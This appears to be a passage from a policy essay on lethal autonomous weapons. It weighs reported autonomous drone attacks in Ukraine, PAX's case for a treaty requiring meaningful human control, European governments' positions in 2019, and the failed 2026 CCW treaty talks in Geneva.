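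The second report is much more explicit. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. People launched ten quadcopters towards the front and switched them to what he called “Terminator mode”, in which the drones searched a defined area and attacked what they found, with no video feed or connection to an operator. Piloted drones then inspected the area and found that the attack had hit “a couple of soldiers, one truck”, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

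If this is right, software selected whom to kill within an area that people had chosen. Kokhanovskyy said, “Everything it sees will be killed,” so civilians' only protection would have been the operators' judgement that none would enter the area.

Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, attributes the claim to Kokhanovskyy, who has a drone start-up and thus a reason to make its products sound effective. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as established, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) uses the more careful wording "if confirmed". But Kokhanovskyy made the claim at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, and he was describing something Ukraine's rules forbid. He had little to gain there from inventing it, so the account is probably true in outline.

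The third attack has the most physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. One computer was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

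Operators apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank, when it arrived. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target. Neither the operators nor the software selected the three people who died, so this case doesn't fit Gault's claim that Russian drones are “deciding which humans to kill”. An ordinary missile aimed at the same place might also have killed those three people. The autonomy matters because nobody could see the civilians and call off the attack.

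The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia computers inside, but their article does not show the drone that killed the three. This is good evidence that Russia was using such drones, but somewhat weaker evidence that one caused this explosion.

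Nvidia's case shows that a company policy can do little once a product is cheap and widely available. The computers cost a few hundred dollars. They are not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get them from resellers, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). A contract clause of the kind PAX recommended would not bind someone who buys the computer second-hand.

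Slijper was right about the direction of events, but his list of 50 arms producers was a less useful guide to who would make the weapons, since the Ukrainian drones came from a start-up and the Russian ones relied on a cheap commercial computer. Such weapons were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), although analysts had noted that Russia had used them in Ukraine and the United States had used them in Iran. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine was testing AI that selects its own targets, and nobody had reported any deaths from it there by late August.

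## What treaty does Kayser want, and how far have governments come?

Kayser wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force and so prohibits weapons that work without it. About 100 states now support binding rules on autonomous weapons. But in November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to start treaty negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Governments agreed only to keep working on a text until 2028 and left open whether it will be binding.

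### What the treaty would prohibit

In *State of AI* (2019), Slijper and colleagues asked states to work towards a treaty (a "legally binding instrument" in diplomatic language) that ensures meaningful human control and prohibits weapons able to select and attack targets autonomously. In the meantime, they wanted an immediate moratorium on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons.

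Read literally, that prohibition would cover some weapons that few people object to. The Goalkeeper and Phalanx air defence guns, for example, can fire at an incoming missile when their sensors detect it. In *Increasing complexity*, Kayser and Pletsch explain that such guns have caused little concern because they operate from a fixed position with the user nearby and fire only at projectiles in the sky, so the user knows roughly what they will hit.

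Kayser and Pletsch made a more precise proposal in 2023. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Users of other autonomous weapons would have to understand what could trigger an attack, know the surroundings, and be able to limit the weapon's operating time, area and types of target.

Under the treaty Kayser wants, armies could still use AI for navigation and refuelling. Kayser and Pletsch call using AI for route finding and inventory management "hardly controversial".

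The ban on targeting people would probably change the most in practice, because it would apply even to a well-understood weapon in a small area. The reported drone test near Bakhmut would have violated it. The reasoning is partly legal, because whether an attacker may target someone depends on what that person is doing. A soldier who surrenders becomes a protected person at once, and a sensor may not detect the surrender. In December 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a call for the same ban, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, on its law blog.

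### Kayser's arguments

The argument from the law of war is that its duties fall on people, who must predict what a weapon will do to judge whether an attack is lawful. This is harder when a sensor reading triggers the attack. The argument is strong for limits on time, area and targets but weaker for a complete ban, since a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may be quite predictable. The 2023 proposal would therefore prohibit weapons on which the user cannot set such limits.

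After an unlawful killing, somebody must also be able to explain what the weapon did and what part people played in it. Otherwise a court may not be able to tell a crime from a malfunction. Belgium told other governments in 2019 that there should never be an accountability gap, because the commander always remains responsible. Even so, it may still be hard to prove that the commander did anything wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants rules that reach beyond individual human intent. Kayser would address the problem earlier, by keeping weapons out of use if nobody can explain their attacks.

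The ethical argument does not depend on how well the technology works. PAX considers it unacceptable to delegate life and death decisions to a machine. Kayser and Pletsch add that a machine attacks a person for matching a simplified profile, without any human moral judgement, and that this undermines human dignity. One reply is that an artillery crew firing at a distant trench doesn't consider each soldier individually either. The American argument that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties is harder to answer. If autonomy did reduce them, PAX would have to argue that how people are killed can matter more than how many are killed, and many people may well agree.

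Kayser's remaining argument is about security. When PAX launched *Crunch Time* in 2018, he predicted that the technology would spread widely, so "the military advantage of these systems will be temporary and limited". The arms race would outlast that advantage and push governments to field weapons before they had thought about the consequences. Opposing weapons might also react to each other in ways that start or escalate a war by accident.

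*State of AI* contains PAX's evidence for an arms race. Slijper and colleagues found that the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea were bringing AI into their military plans. Spending was also rising, most notably in the United States, where the Pentagon had committed $2 billion over five years to AI research through its agency DARPA. Officials increasingly talked about the danger of falling behind. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned against waiting for a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

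This is good evidence that states were competing in military AI, but much weaker evidence that they were competing to remove people from decisions to kill. Some of the report's examples suggest the opposite. The South Korean company DoDAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire automatically, but all its customers asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password and then give the command to shoot. American commanders were also reluctant to give up control, partly because they did not trust machine learning.

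Slijper and colleagues quote the weapons expert Paul Scharre on why this caution might not last. Scharre thinks the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the assumption that others might build them, and that this assumption risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. The war in Ukraine has since added a more practical reason, which is that a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam.

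Kayser was right that the technology would spread, as the cheap Nvidia computers in Russian drones suggest. But a temporary advantage can decide a battle, and a country under attack may not care whether its advantage will last five years.

### What European governments said in March 2019

Kayser and Denk note in *Keeping Control* that the European Parliament called for a ban in 2014, before Kayser began comparing governments' positions. A year after *Keeping Control*, *Crunch Time* described general agreement among European states that there was a "red line" beyond which autonomy in weapons became unacceptable, though it was less clear where to draw it.

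For *Convergence?*, Kayser and Beck analysed statements from the UN meeting of March 2019. They count 20 European states that spoke there and describe the positions of 13 in some detail. These eight show the range:

| State | Human control | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | People cannot hand legal responsibility to machines | Wanted binding limits and was ready to negotiate |
| Belgium | Needed in both design and use, particularly in selecting targets | A strong political declaration, a treaty or both |
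| France | Wanted further discussion | Political commitments; a treaty would be premature |
| Germany | People must make the ultimate decision on life and death | A political declaration |
| Ireland | A person should be the only decision maker in targeting | A declaration first, but saw merit in a treaty |
| Netherlands | Several people can share control over the targeting process | Existing law was adequate, perhaps with a guide to interpreting it |
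| Poland | Some critical functions should never pass beyond human control | Existing law was enough, with guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Safeguards throughout a weapon's life, not just an operator in the loop | Opposed negotiating a treaty; open to a code of conduct |

France and Germany had jointly proposed the political declaration. It would not be legally binding, though Luxembourg saw it as a foundation for further steps, possibly including a treaty.

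Kayser and Beck were right that governments had converged on the principle of human control, but governments could use that term for different policies. Ireland wanted a person to decide on each attack, while the British version could allow a machine to make several attacks within limits that people had set in advance.

Official statements also can't show what a country's armed forces buy or how they use it. A government can sincerely endorse human control and still order a missile that picks its own target within an assigned area, if it counts assigning the area as control. PAX knew of no statements at the meeting from 16 delegations, including Italy, Norway and Denmark, so the agreement is only among those that spoke.

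Kayser and Beck saw the CCW's consensus rule as the main obstacle. In 2019 the expert group added a guiding principle on the interaction between people and machines, but it does not include the term "human control", which most states supported. In the group's draft report, even the word "development", in a passage about developing a framework, was still in brackets because states had not agreed to it. Kayser and Beck asked whether the willing states would get further by working together. They accepted that major military powers often stay out of weapons treaties, but argued that the treaties still influence how those powers behave.

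### Would a treaty work?

Several governments thought existing law was enough. The UK told the March 2019 meeting that it had seen no empirical evidence of shortcomings in the law of war. The Netherlands argued that weapons beyond meaningful human control were already illegal.

Austria had a good answer, which was that governments have no clear common standard for checking whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this check, but each government does its own, so two governments could examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. The Dutch argument also partly supports a treaty, since the Netherlands should give up little by writing down a prohibition that already exists. Cottier (2023), reporting for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, proposed that all states recognise that such weapons can never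 comply with the law. He presented this as a middle way between an outright ban and no regulation, though it comes close to what Kayser wants.

The Netherlands' other, stronger objection was that a binding duty of meaningful human control was not feasible while governments disagreed about what the concept meant. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, say the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that helps dialogue, but they also think it needs more precise content. Governments can easily agree on a phrase that each of them reads differently, but that ambiguity is a serious problem in a treaty.

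Kayser and Pletsch tried to solve this by replacing the phrase with checkable conditions. A weapon's target profile, meaning the sensor readings that trigger an attack, would have to be narrow and could not change during a mission without human approval. A treaty could also forbid the weapon from learning while it operates. They mention software meant to tell wolves from huskies that had instead learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A weapon with a similar flaw might attack anything in a place where tanks are usually found.

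These conditions are much clearer than "meaningful". They still don't set a limit in minutes or square kilometres, which is probably sensible because an hour over the open sea is very different from an hour over a city. The law of war already relies on this kind of judgement when it forbids "excessive" harm to civilians.

The rule on "black-box" systems is harder to apply. Kayser and Pletsch would not allow algorithms to be used in targeting if users cannot sufficiently understand them. But they also compare the user to a driver, who needs to know what the car will do but not how the engine works. Modern image recognition mostly relies on neural networks, which are difficult to explain. If thorough testing can give users enough understanding, many of these systems might be acceptable. If it can't, the rule would prohibit most AI target recognition, and far fewer armed forces would accept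 the treaty.

A treaty would also be difficult to enforce. Kayser and Beck write that it could include measures for verification and compliance, but they do not explain how these would work. It may be impossible to tell from a weapon's hardware how much control people have, as with South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, and a software update could remove human control from many other weapons. Compliance would be easier to check after an attack, from wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia, so a treaty might expose some violations, but only after people had died.

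The UK also predicted that the states best able to build these weapons would refuse to join, so a treaty would have no practical effect. It was probably right about who would refuse, but it is less certain that the treaty would then have no effect. Governments negotiated the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China, and Kayser and Beck cite it as an example of a treaty that makes the law unambiguous. But they do not measure how much such treaties restrain countries that stay out, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 because it felt threatened by Russia.

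A country that joined Kayser's treaty would not have to give up all AI drones. It could keep drones that finish an attack by themselves after an operator has picked the target, as most AI drones in Ukraine do, but it would have to give up machines that search for people to kill.

### The UN talks to December 2026

By 2023, 55 states had joined a statement at the CCW that supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, the same structure that Kayser and Pletsch propose. Supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the three, to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons. The resolution does not require any country to change its weapons, but PAX welcomed it as additional pressure for a treaty.

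The CCW's expert group adopted its report in September 2026, ahead of the convention's Review Conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report heavily watered down and blames both countries. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement is not neutral. But he gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

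The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda that day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A less ambitious proposal would have allowed until 2028. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

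Those numbers did not help much under the consensus rule. By Friday afternoon, Løvold writes, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, under the revised text, states were only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

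ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see it positively or negatively. The critics seem closer to the truth. States made a small advance on the expert group's old mandate by setting a date and asking for an instrument instead of only elements of one, but Russia and the United States can still block any binding text.

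Russia deserves most of the blame for the final wording, since in Løvold's account it rejected the last version with "negotiate" in it. But the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

European governments have moved toward a treaty since 2019, some further than others. Belgium, which was then open to either a declaration or a treaty, helped lead the push for a treaty in 2026 alongside Austria and Ireland. The Netherlands, France, Germany, Poland and the UK were not among the proposal's seven sponsors. They did not necessarily oppose a treaty, since many more states supported binding rules than sponsored the proposal.

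After the talks, Reuters quoted Nicole van Rooijen, not Kayser, as the campaign's representative. The best guide to Kayser's current position is PAX's web page, where the organization still calls for a treaty and points to growing attention in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council.

Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be prepared to leave the CCW process, as Kayser and Beck suggested seven years ago. The willing states could then write clearer rules and finish sooner. But Russia, which has already used such drones in Ukraine, would almost certainly not sign.
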